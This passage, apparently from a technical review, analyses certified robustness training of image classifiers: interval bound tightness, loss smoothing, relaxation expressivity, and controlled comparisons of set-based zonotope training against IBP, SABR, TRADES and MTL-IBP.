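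The tighter methods were difficult to repair. One modification made CROWN continuous but also much looser, and networks trained with it did worse than those trained with the original. None of the modified methods outperformed intervals.

### Why interval bounds become tight during training

The tightness scores in the table come from an ordinarily trained network, but training with intervals changes the network so that intervals bound its outputs more tightly. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this tightness with a ratio $\tau$, the width of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the width of the box that interval propagation computes. A ratio of 1 means the intervals are exact. Multiplying all the weights of a layer by a constant leaves $\tau$ unchanged, so shrinking the outputs cannot improve it.

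Most of their theorems concern deep linear networks, which have several weight matrices but no ReLUs. For two layers and an input box with radii $r$, the true output radii are $|W_2 W_1|\,r$. Interval propagation gives $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r$, which can be larger because positive and negative contributions no longer cancel.

The small network with two ReLUs from the earlier sections is linear around $(1,\ 0.5)$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.25. Its first layer computes the sum and difference of the inputs, and the margin subtracts one from the other:

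$$W_2 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |W_2|\,|W_1| = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The true radius of the margin is $2\varepsilon$ and the interval radius is $4\varepsilon$, so $\tau = 0.5$. Now leave out the ReLUs and replace the second hidden unit with $-x_1 - 2x_2$:

$$W_2 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |W_2|\,|W_1| = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

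Both radii are now $5\varepsilon$. Each input moves the two hidden units in opposite directions, and the subtraction gives their contributions to the output the same sign. The contributions therefore don't cancel, and the intervals are exact. Mao and colleagues prove that a two-layer linear network has exact intervals for every input box if and only if, for each input-output pair, no two hidden units contribute with opposite signs.

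This restriction is severe when there are several outputs. If all the weights are nonzero, the signs of any three entries in a two-by-two block of $W_2 W_1$ determine the sign of the fourth. Such a network cannot compute both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ with exact intervals. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely. Mao and colleagues use this restriction to explain why interval training lowers clean accuracy.

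At the start of training, intervals are very loose. For a two-layer linear network with $n$ hidden units and independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero, the ratio of the expected widths is

$$\tau = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n}{2}\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With 500 hidden units, this is 0.056. For a network of $L$ layers, the ratio is at most the two-layer value for the narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power $L/2$ (rounded down). Six layers with 500 units each therefore start below 0.0002. The variance of the weights does not appear in the formula, so Shi and colleagues' initialisation keeps the intervals from growing but doesn't make them any tighter.

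The theorem that interval training raises $\tau$ needs much stronger assumptions. The network must be linear, the inputs must lie between $-1$ and 1, and $\tau$ must be the same for every input-output pair. Small changes to the weights must also affect the true slopes of the network far less than the slopes that intervals use. If the absolute slopes of one output add up to 10, the effect on the true slopes must be about 22 times weaker. Under these conditions, a small gradient step on the difference between the interval loss and the ordinary loss does not lower $\tau$. But the training objective also includes the ordinary loss, which could lower it. The proof checker Lean has verified the proofs, so the remaining uncertainty is how well the assumptions describe real networks.

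Mao and colleagues tested the predictions on ReLU networks by computing $\tau$ for very small boxes around test images. On a small digit classifier, this estimate was within 0.5% of the exact value up to the training radius. They also compared methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, taking the accuracies for COLT from earlier work:

| Training | τ at 2/255 | Clean | Verified | τ at 8/255 | Clean | Verified |
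|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Interval training makes intervals nearly exact, and clean accuracy falls as $\tau$ rises. The effect on verified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, the network with the tightest intervals has the lowest verified accuracy, and a complete verifier can prove far more about the others. At 8/255, the networks with tight intervals have higher verified accuracy. High tightness is therefore one way to make a network verifiable, but at small radii it loses a lot of accuracy.

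The theory also favours wide networks over deep ones. If data from a very high-dimensional space pass through a random 100-dimensional bottleneck and back, interval propagation multiplies the radius by about 64, while the smallest possible box grows only about eightfold. In the experiments, accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers but kept rising with width. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised SABR's verified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.8% to 63.3%. Mao and colleagues write that wider networks did better in every setting, but their figures for IBP at 8/255 fall slightly, from 34.2% to 34.0%.

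### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the obstacle, averaging them out should let tight bounds train well. Balauca and colleagues replace the loss at the weights $\theta$ with its average over random changes to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L(\theta + \sigma z)\big]$$

Here $z$ has independent standard normal entries and $\sigma$ sets the amount of smoothing. The paper's theorem is that $L_\sigma$ is continuous and infinitely differentiable if $L$ grows no faster than $e^{|\theta|^{2-\delta}}$ for some $\delta$ between 0 and 2. If the weights are bounded, the steepness of $L_\sigma$ is also bounded. According to the theorem, smoothing also makes each local optimum less sharp.

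The theorem does not guarantee that a minimum of the smoothed loss is a good minimum of the original loss. On a small convolutional network, $\sigma = 0.00005$ removed a bad local minimum of the CROWN loss, while a value ten times larger flattened the loss almost completely.

The average has no simple formula for a real network, so training has to estimate its gradient. One method, PGPE, does this by comparing the loss at pairs of randomly changed weights, without computing ordinary gradients. It is slow, using 256 samples per step in these experiments. The alternative, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights and is up to 40 times faster.

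However, RGS does not follow the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps. For the single neuron with $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed CROWN bound has a slope of about $-0.3$ at $w = 0$, because the downward jump outweighs the rising line after it. RGS averages the ordinary gradients, none of which include the jump, so it gets $+0.5$ and would move $w$ in the wrong direction. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not cover RGS for discontinuous losses, so its good results on larger networks are experimental findings.

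With PGPE, the order reversed, and CROWN beat intervals on both datasets at both radii. At the smaller radii, CROWN with PGPE also beat intervals with ordinary training, by 91.5% to 91.2% on digits and 39.0% to 37.7% on CIFAR-10. At the larger radii it did not, reaching 22.2% against 25.7% on CIFAR-10. The PGPE comparison may favour CROWN because training began from adversarially trained networks, on which intervals are extremely loose.

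RGS allowed larger networks. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, CROWN with smoothing reached a verified accuracy of 54.9%, compared with 53.8% for MTL-IBP and 45.4% for plain intervals. CROWN reached 53.2% even without smoothing. The paradox therefore does not always hold, since the tighter bound trained far better than plain intervals on this network and at this radius. Network size still mattered more than smoothing, since MTL-IBP reached 63.2% on a seven-layer network that was too large to train with CROWN.

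### What a network can compute if its bounds must be exact

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) asks which functions with finitely many linear pieces a ReLU network can compute if a given bounding method must find the network's exact output range on every input box. If no such network exists for a function, even a perfect optimiser could not find one.

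With a single input, tighter methods allow more functions. Intervals can be exact for any such function that never decreases, but not for $|x|$. CROWN with a fixed choice of lower line can also be exact for every convex function, which includes $|x|$. With two inputs, even the maximum is out of reach for every method that bounds each ReLU separately, zonotopes included. The obvious network computes $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the line above the ReLU gives

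$$x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2 + 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + 1) \le 1.5$$

although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network avoids the problem on every box.

The impossibility result applies only to exact bounds. An earlier theorem shows that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network, possibly an enormous one, approximates the function with interval bounds that are correct to within that tolerance on every box. The impossibility result therefore does not show that interval or zonotope training must have low accuracy.

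Bounding several ReLUs together removes the difficulty with the maximum. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that a method that encloses one ReLU's output jointly with all the inputs to its layer gives the exact upper limit of 1. They also prove that for any flat-sided input region and any error, however large, some ReLU network makes such a method's bound wrong by at least that much. This holds even if the method treats any fixed fraction of the layers jointly, short of all of them.

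Their main positive theorem is weaker than it sounds. For any ReLU network and any one input region, they construct an equivalent network on which the tightest layer-by-layer method is exact. The construction clips the output to its true range, so one has to know the answer beforehand. Clipping also makes plain intervals exact on a single box. If the true range is $[a, b]$ and $h$ is the original output, the network can compute

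$$b - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(b - a - \mathrm{ReLU}(h - a)\big)$$

and interval arithmetic returns exactly $[a, b]$, however loose the bounds on $h$ were. The advantage of joint bounds appears only when one network has to be exact on many boxes, as in the example of the maximum.

Both groups suggest that training with tighter bounds could produce better networks, but this is still a conjecture. Their theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a network fitted to one set of images performs well on others. The theorem about perfect optimisers has the same limitation, because it holds for test images only if one chooses the weights with knowledge of those images. Verified accuracy on new data therefore has to be measured by experiment.

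### Penalising set size instead of a worst-case bound

The theorems about training concern losses built from worst-case bounds, and none of these experiments penalised set size. Some of the arguments also apply to set-based training. For ReLUs, Koller and colleagues use the same enclosure as DeepZ, whose slope and error band change continuously with the weights. The centre and generators therefore change continuously too, so the set-based loss has no jumps.

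High sensitivity could be a problem for set-based training, because the generators depend on the same slopes that give zonotope bounds their high degree. For the single neuron, though, the penalty doesn't have the dip seen in the lower bound. The enclosure has generators $(1 + w)/2$ and $(1 - w^2)/4$, and its F-radius rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $w$ goes from $-1$ to 1. Whether this remains true in deep networks is unknown.

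Training with zonotopes largely removes the pressure towards special sign patterns. In a linear network, a zonotope is exact whatever the signs of the weights, and its F-radius depends only on the product of the weight matrices. Training therefore does not discourage cancellation, and the network can still compute functions such as the sum and difference of two inputs. This could allow higher clean accuracy than interval training. Some of the pressure returns in ReLU networks when the program carries error bands forward as intervals to save computation.

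The one direct test fits this account. Koller and colleagues obtained higher verified accuracy on handwritten digits with zonotopes than with intervals under the same size penalty, the reverse of the paradox. The test is mild because the paradox is weak for digits at small radii, even with worst-case losses.

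## Controlled comparisons on image classification

In the most direct test of set-based training, Koller and colleagues used it, TRADES, IBP and SABR to train the same convolutional network architecture. They reimplemented the three competing methods and checked their code by reproducing the results in the original papers. This removes many of the differences in code and data handling that make scores from separate papers hard to compare.

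The network had four convolutional layers with 32 or 64 filters each, followed by two fully connected layers of 512 units. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers, cropped to single digits) and TinyImageNet (larger photographs in 200 classes). A 40-step PGD search gave the attack accuracy, and one zonotope pass over the full box gave the fast-verified accuracy. Each figure is the mean of the best three of five training runs.

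| Dataset | Radius ε | τ | Set-based attack accuracy | Set-based fast-verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | above IBP and SABR | 95.89%, against 95.58% for the runner-up |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.01 | above IBP and SABR | behind the leader |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.005 | above IBP and SABR | 37.79%, against 39.96% for SABR |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 0.1 | above IBP and SABR | 0.02% |

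TRADES had the highest attack accuracy, but its fast-verified accuracy was 0% on every dataset. Set-based training produced networks that were less accurate under attack than those trained with TRADES but much easier to verify, except on TinyImageNet. Its networks were more accurate under attack than those trained with IBP and SABR, but generally no easier to verify.

The lead on MNIST is 31 digits out of 10,000, or 0.31 percentage points. Sampling error on a test set of this size is about 0.2 percentage points for each method, and the lead is also within the spread between training runs, so the result is best read as a tie. The deficit on CIFAR-10 is seven times as large as the MNIST lead.

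On TinyImageNet, the zonotope pass verified about two images in 10,000. Each image has 12,288 values, four times as many as in CIFAR-10, and the correct logit must exceed 199 others instead of nine. A weak penalty does not obviously explain the result, because $\tau$ was twenty times as large as on CIFAR-10, although the two values of $\tau$ are not strictly comparable because the F-radius divides by the number of classes.

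### What the attack figures measure

Koller and colleagues report their attack results as "falsified accuracy", which must mean the share of images that survived the attack, although the name suggests the share on which it succeeded. An early version of the paper defines the term as the network's accuracy on images altered by PGD. In the later tables, the figure lies between the clean accuracy and the fast-verified accuracy, as a survival rate should. Reading it as a failure rate would make the networks trained with TRADES seem the most vulnerable, when they were the least vulnerable.

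The attack's step size is a more serious concern. Each of the 40 steps has size 0.01, which suits MNIST, where a pixel may change by up to 0.1. On CIFAR-10 a pixel may change by only 0.008, so the first step from the original image overshoots the box of allowed images and is clipped back to its edge. On TinyImageNet one step is longer than the full width of the box, so the search can only move between corners. This may do little harm, because the loss is often nearly linear over such a small box, and a linear loss has its maximum at a corner.

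The step size could also be a fraction of the radius. The PGD attacks used in training start with a step of 0.5, which makes sense only as a fraction. If the same convention applied in testing, 40 steps could move a pixel by at most 40% of the radius. The attack would then be weak, and the attack accuracies could be far above the true robust accuracies. The fast-verified figures would be unaffected because they do not depend on an attack.

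### Why TRADES scores zero

A fast-verified accuracy of 0% for a network trained with TRADES means that the proofs fail at the radius tested. A zonotope pass may still prove robustness at smaller radii. Koller and colleagues also searched for the largest radius they could verify for each of the first 1,000 MNIST test digits, using ten rounds of binary search per digit. The table lists these radii with the average size of the output sets.

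| Training | Mean provable radius | Spread | Largest provable radius | Average output set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.072 | 0.014 | 0.109 | 276 |
| IBP | 0.186 | 0.053 | 0.244 | 4.77 |
| SABR | 0.179 | 0.048 | 0.242 | 5.26 |
| Set-based | 0.178 | 0.049 | 0.268 | 1.85 |

The mean for TRADES is below the test radius of 0.1, and the largest value is barely above it. If the spread is the standard deviation across digits, Cantelli's inequality implies that at least 70% of the digits have a provable radius above 0.05, whatever the shape of the distribution. At that radius, TRADES would have had a respectable fast-verified accuracy, though still well below that of the other three methods.

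Among those three, smaller output sets did not bring larger provable radii, probably in part because the size penalty also shrinks the logits. Set-based training achieved the largest radius for any single digit. Its mean radius is 4% below IBP's. That difference is probably too large to come from the choice of digits alone, but another training run could easily change it.

### How much weight to give the set size

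The best evidence of the size penalty's effect comes from a series of CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in $\tau$. To save computation, Koller and colleagues used a much smaller architecture for this series, with two convolutional layers of five and ten filters and one fully connected layer of 100 units.

| τ | Clean | Attack | Fast-verified | Attack minus fast-verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4% | 50.8% | 32.0% | 18.8 |
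| 0.005 | 60.0% | 50.9% | 38.5% | 12.4 |
| 0.01 | 59.3% | 50.4% | 39.6% | 10.8 |
| 0.05 | 56.8% | 48.8% | 41.1% | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 54.9% | 47.9% | 41.6% | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 50.5% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 45.6% | 41.3% | 36.1% | 5.2 |

A very small penalty produced most of the gain in fast-verified accuracy with little loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\tau$ from 0 to 0.005 increased fast-verified accuracy by 6.5 percentage points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Raising it further to 0.1 added 3.1 points of fast-verified accuracy but reduced clean accuracy by another 5.1 points and attack accuracy by 3.0 points. Beyond 0.1, all three accuracies fell.

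The penalty never made the network noticeably more accurate under attack. Attack accuracy was 50.8% without it and 50.9% at its highest, a difference much smaller than the spread of about 0.6 between runs. Instead, the penalty allowed a zonotope pass to prove robustness that the network already had. This fits the first half of the claim for set-based training, that it makes networks easier to verify. On this dataset, the accuracy under attack must come from some other part of the method.

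The decline at large $\tau$ occurs because training can shrink an output enclosure either by reducing the relaxation error or by flattening the function, and flattening the function hurts performance. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) analyze this effect exactly for a different kind of network, which subtracts one non-decreasing function from another. They enclose its outputs by evaluating the two functions at opposite corners of the input box.

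Their example is the tent-shaped function $1 - |x - 1|$ for $x$ between 0 and 2, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. It can be written as a difference in many ways, including these two:

$$x - 2\max(x-1,\,0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min(x,\,1) - \max(x-1,\,0)$$

The first version gives the enclosure $[-2, 2]$ and the second gives $[-1, 1]$. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width cannot be less than the total rise and fall of the function, which here is 2. The second version has already reached that limit, so a heavier penalty can only flatten the tent and make the network fit its data less well.

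The CIFAR-10 figures show the same pattern, although the theorem doesn't cover ordinary ReLU networks enclosed by zonotopes. As $\tau$ rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the gap between attack and fast-verified accuracy narrowed by only about one point, while clean accuracy fell by 9.4 points. Little relaxation error was left to remove, and the penalty mostly made the network less sensitive to its input.

The series also casts doubt on the CIFAR-10 result in the main comparison, where $\tau$ was 0.005. With $\tau = 0.1$, the small network reached a fast-verified accuracy of 41.6%, higher than the 39.96% that SABR reached on a much larger network. A heavier penalty might therefore have put set-based training ahead, though with somewhat lower clean and attack accuracy. But SABR might also do better on the small network, since set-based training did slightly better there than on the larger network at the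 same $\tau$ (38.5% against 37.8%).

### Proofs without a size penalty

Even without the penalty ($\tau = 0$), the zonotope pass verified 32.0% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the small network reached 89.4% on MNIST. Since TRADES scored 0% on both datasets, something in the method other than the penalty must make networks easier to verify.

The attacks may be part of the explanation, since these experiments evidently used input sets built from attacks, which makes training at $\tau = 0$ resemble adversarial training. This would explain why the attack accuracy is already at its highest there. It could also explain some of the proofs on CIFAR-10, because adversarial training of a small network at a small radius does produce some verifiable images. In the early version of their paper, Koller and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 100 units against PGD, and a zonotope pass verified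 15.6% of the CIFAR-10 images.

This explanation fails on MNIST, where the radius is much larger. A PGD-trained network with only two layers of 100 units had a fast-verified accuracy of 0.6%. That network was fully connected, so it is only loosely comparable to a small convolutional network, but the gap between 0.6% and 89.4% is probably too large to be explained by attacks and small size.

A more promising explanation lies in the accuracy term, which depends on the width of the sets through their centres. When the input range of a ReLU has centre $p$ and radius $r$ and crosses zero, the formulas for the slope and the error band put the centre of the output at

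$$\frac{(p+r)^2}{4r}$$

This exceeds the true value $\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$ by $(r - |p|)^2/(4r)$. In the small worked example, $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0.8$, so the excess is 0.028, which is the shift in the wrong class's logit.

When $r$ is much larger than $|p|$, the expression is close to $p/2 + r/4$, which is linear in $p$. With a radius of 5, moving $p$ from $-0.5$ to 0 and then to 0.5 changes the output from 1.01 to 1.25 and then to 1.51. With a radius of 0.5, the same inputs give 0, 0.125 and 0.5, which is still clearly a curve. A network in which every range is very wide therefore behaves almost like a linear classifier along its chain of centres, and linear classifiers perform poorly on photographs.

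To lower the cross-entropy at the centre, such a network has to recover some of its nonlinearity by narrowing its ranges relative to their distance from zero, which also reduces the relaxation error. The gradient of the accuracy term reaches the generators even without a penalty. For a single unit, this gradient can favour a wider range, so the argument applies to the network as a whole.

No experiment has isolated this effect. One could train the small network on the same attacked inputs as single points, without sets, and verify it in the same way. If its fast-verified accuracy on MNIST stayed near zero, the improvement would be due to the set computation, but if it rose towards 89%, the improvement would be due to the attacks and the small network.

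### Zonotopes and intervals under the same penalty

Koller and colleagues also kept the size penalty and changed only how the sets pass through the network. They ran this test on MNIST with the larger convolutional design.

| Sets during training | Attack | Fast-verified |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, their enclosure | 97.71% | 97.08% |
| Zonotopes, DeepZ's enclosure | 97.61% | 96.88% |
| Intervals | 96.60% | 95.96% |

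Training with zonotopes beat training with intervals by 1.1 percentage points on both attack accuracy and fast-verified accuracy. The gap between the two measures is 0.6 points in each case, so the networks trained with intervals were less robust but no harder to verify relative to their robustness. Tighter sets seem to have helped by distorting the training less.

The two zonotope enclosures should be identical here, because they differ only for S-shaped functions such as tanh and this network uses ReLUs. The difference of 0.2 points is either ordinary variation between training runs or the result of applying DeepZ's rule for S-shaped functions to the ReLUs. That rule would give the line through every undecided ReLU a slope of zero, which amounts to replacing the ReLU's output with an interval. Neither explanation gives evidence that the new enclosure trains better networks. A proper test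 would use a tanh network, where the two enclosures differ.

These figures also show how uncertain the main MNIST result is. The same method, network design and dataset gave 97.08% here but 95.89% in the main comparison. That difference is almost four times set-based training's lead over the runner-up in the main comparison, so details of the set-up evidently matter more than the choice between the leading methods. Even the version with intervals scored 95.96% here, slightly above set-based training's result in the main comparison.

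The true robust accuracy of these networks lies between the verified accuracy of 97.08% and the 97.71% measured under attack. A stronger attack could lower the upper figure by at most 0.63 points, and a stronger verifier could raise the lower one by at most the same amount. For digits at this perturbation radius, one polynomial-time verification pass is enough to settle nearly every case.

### Earlier results on fully connected networks

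The early version of the paper reported a more flattering comparison. Koller and colleagues had trained fully connected networks, the largest with seven layers of 250 units, and verified the IBP and SABR networks with intervals and all others with zonotopes. Each cell gives the clean, attack and fast-verified accuracy of the largest network, in percent:

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | SVHN, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 |
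|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1 / 36.5 / 0.0 | 81.9 / 57.0 / 0.0 | 51.0 / 15.2 / 0.0 |
| PGD | 98.8 / 92.4 / 0.0 | 84.3 / 67.9 / 0.0 | 56.2 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| TRADES | 98.9 / 92.0 / 0.0 | 84.6 / 68.5 / 0.1 | 56.1 / 38.5 / 0.0 |
| IBP | 96.0 / 90.6 / 82.1 | 75.2 / 66.4 / 53.3 | 29.3 / 27.7 / 20.4 |
| SABR | 94.9 / 89.8 / 71.4 | 75.3 / 67.0 / 47.6 | 38.7 / 34.5 / 11.0 |
| Set-based | 97.4 / 93.5 / 85.4 | 83.9 / 72.7 / 55.9 | 55.6 / 41.7 / 26.2 |

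Set-based training had the highest attack accuracy and fast-verified accuracy on all three datasets, and its clean accuracy was within about 1.5 points of the best. This pattern did not hold with convolutional networks, where TRADES regained the lead under attack and SABR verified more CIFAR-10 images, so the two-part claim does not fully hold against every competitor. In the early abstract, Koller and colleagues wrote that set-based networks "consistently match or outperform" those from the leading methods, but in the published abstract they claim only "competitive performance".

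When the fully connected CIFAR-10 network grew from five layers of 100 units to seven layers of 250, IBP's clean accuracy dropped from 42.8% to 29.3% and SABR's from 45.9% to 38.7%. A larger network can represent more functions, so the drop probably reflects poor training rather than a limit of interval bounds. PGD training's clean accuracy rose with the larger network, but its attack accuracy fell from 42.7% to 39.3%, which looks like overfitting to the attacks on the training images. Set-based training stayed at 41% to 42%. Its size penalty may restrain overfitting in fully connected networks, which lack the built-in regularity of convolutions.

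Even then, the order was different on smaller networks. With two layers of 100 units on MNIST, IBP verified 84.0% of the digits, SABR 81.0% and set-based training 76.1%. With five layers, IBP and set-based training were close, at 81.8% and 81.0%. Koller and colleagues point out that the set-based figure kept rising with network size, although larger networks usually accumulate more relaxation error. They infer that their method makes networks easier to verify. On CIFAR-10, however, the set-based figure fell from 30.7% to 26.2% as the network grew.

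The same tables allow a rough comparison between a size penalty and a worst-case bound when both use zonotopes. For the five-layer design, Koller and colleagues report 81.0% on MNIST and 30.7% on CIFAR-10 for set-based training, and quote 67.0% and 10.0% for Mirman and colleagues' DiffAI. They take this to confirm that a loss on the entire set uses the zonotope better than a bound does. However, the DiffAI figures are from 2018 and come from different training settings, without the initialisation and schedules that later greatly improved bound-based training. A fair test would train networks with each loss using the same code.

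### Training time

| Training | Convolutional, MNIST | Fully connected, MNIST | Fully connected, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| IBP | 19.9 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| TRADES | 49.6 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| SABR | 52.0 | 16.1 | 25.4 |
| Set-based | 61.2 | 20.0 | 421.1 |

These times are in seconds for one pass through the training data. For the convolutional network, set-based training took ten times as long as ordinary training and three times as long as IBP, but only about 20% longer than TRADES or SABR, where attacks take up most of the training time. The full schedule of 70 passes would take about 71 minutes, compared with 23 for IBP and 7 for ordinary training.

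The last column shows the effect of not reducing the number of generators. The fully connected experiments appear to have used the full input box, with one generator per pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an image of a digit, and the time per pass rose 21-fold. At that speed, the 160 passes of the later CIFAR-10 schedule would take nearly 19 hours. Larger images therefore need the attack-built sets, which have fewer generators.

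Fingerhut and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the network instead of the sets. Their training also penalises the size of an enclosure, but each step needs only three ordinary forward passes, one for the prediction error and two for the enclosure. They have tested this on regression and on models of dynamical systems, where the fit was slightly worse than that of a conventional network in six of seven settings. For example, their three-layer network for the pendulum explained 0.988 of the variance, compared with 0.994 for the conventional network. It is not yet known whether the design could classify images.

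### What could change the ranking

Averaging the best three of five runs inflates every method's score, especially when a method's results vary widely between runs. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the best three average about 0.55 standard deviations above the true mean, and the spread among them understates the real variation. Koller and colleagues defend their procedure by noting that most papers report only the best score, without saying how many runs they made. Their procedure is better than that, but averaging all five runs would have been better still, particularly for assessing a lead of 0.3 points.

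The choice of verifier probably matters more. A zonotope pass is the same kind of computation that set-based training uses to shrink its sets, whereas IBP and SABR adapt a network to intervals. Zhang and colleagues found that an IBP-trained network can verify much worse with CROWN than with intervals. Verifying every network with zonotopes may therefore understate what one fast pass could prove about the IBP and SABR networks. The early experiments were fairer in this respect. Interval bounds take so little compute that a tester could run both passes on every network and count an image as verified if either succeeds.

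Verifying with a single pass also favours methods designed for it. SABR's published results rely on branch and bound, and in the early version Koller and colleagues attribute the low scores of their IBP and SABR networks to the choice of verifier. A complete verifier can prove far more about a SABR network than one pass can. Fast-verified accuracy therefore suits a system that must check inputs as they arrive, but it is the wrong measure for comparing the networks' robustness.

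The baselines may not have been at their best either. For IBP, SABR and TRADES, Koller and colleagues kept as close as they could to the original papers' settings, which were chosen for other networks. The weight $\tau$ had a separate value for each dataset. All the networks used batch normalisation and Shi and colleagues' weight initialisation, but the list of training settings does not include the two penalties that accompany this initialisation. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the initialisation did not help IBP without them.

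The networks are also smaller than usual in this field, as Koller and colleagues acknowledge. Network size can matter more than the training method, and a larger network greatly improved MTL-IBP in Balauca and colleagues' comparison. Set-based training might not benefit as much, given the collapse on TinyImageNet and the falling CIFAR-10 scores of the larger fully connected networks.

The main comparison tests each method at a single setting, although $\tau$ in set-based training and the size of the small boxes in SABR both trade one kind of accuracy for another. On CIFAR-10, set-based training had the higher attack accuracy and SABR the higher fast-verified accuracy, but two settings of the same method could differ in this way too. In the series with varying $\tau$, raising it from 0.005 to 0.05 increased fast-verified accuracy by 2.6 points, more than the 2.2-point gap between the two methods.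 Ranking them would require varying both parameters and comparing the best fast-verified accuracy each method reaches at the same clean accuracy.

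## Retuned comparisons and tests by attack

Koller and colleagues' ranking may reflect differences in tuning rather than in the methods themselves. Two groups have measured how much tuning matters for bound-based training. Neither included set-based training, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. They show what its competitors can achieve and how strongly the ranking depends on the verifier.

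### Equal tuning

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) implemented the main bound-based methods in one code base and used each to train the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7. They searched a grid of settings for every method and checked the results with the same complete verifier, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. They also corrected an error in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation. Those programs changed a layer's mean and variance more than once before each weight update, so the parts of a combined loss came from slightly different networks.

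Verified accuracy rose for most methods, and the older ones often gained the most. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP was 0.52 percentage points behind the best method in the published results, but only 0.15 points behind after tuning. Most of IBP's gain came from better settings. With the old settings, the new code verified 93.18% of the digits, compared with 93.10% in the literature and 93.80% after tuning. On a smaller five-layer network, IBP verified 81.8% and MTL-IBP 91.5% with De Palma, Bunel and colleagues' code and settings. With the new code and settings, IBP verified 92.9% and MTL-IBP 92.5%.

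Mao and colleagues tuned for verified accuracy alone. Kaulen and colleagues object that every method can trade clean accuracy for verified accuracy, so comparing methods at one setting each reveals little about which is better. They looked for each method's Pareto front, the settings for which no other setting improves one kind of accuracy without lowering the other. For each method and benchmark, they trained 300 networks in three searches of 100, using a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next settings. They used quick bounds to compute a provisional verified accuracy for every network, then ran αβ-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, on the networks at the front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

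The table gives clean and verified accuracy in percent, with one point from each front in the last column. All the retuned networks use the CNN7 design.

| Benchmark | Method | Earlier papers | Grid search | Front search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| | SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
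| | MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.9 / 35.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.3 / 33.4 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| | SABR | 52.4 / 35.1 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.9 / 17.9 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.6 / 17.9 | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
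| | SABR | 28.9 / 20.5 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.6 / 26.1 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Earlier papers had tuned several of these methods poorly. After retuning, the gap in verified accuracy between CROWN-IBP and the better-performing MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 shrank from 9.3 points to 3.6. On TinyImageNet, SABR's gap to MTL-IBP shrank from 5.6 points to 1.8, and SABR overtook MTL-IBP in accuracy on clean images.

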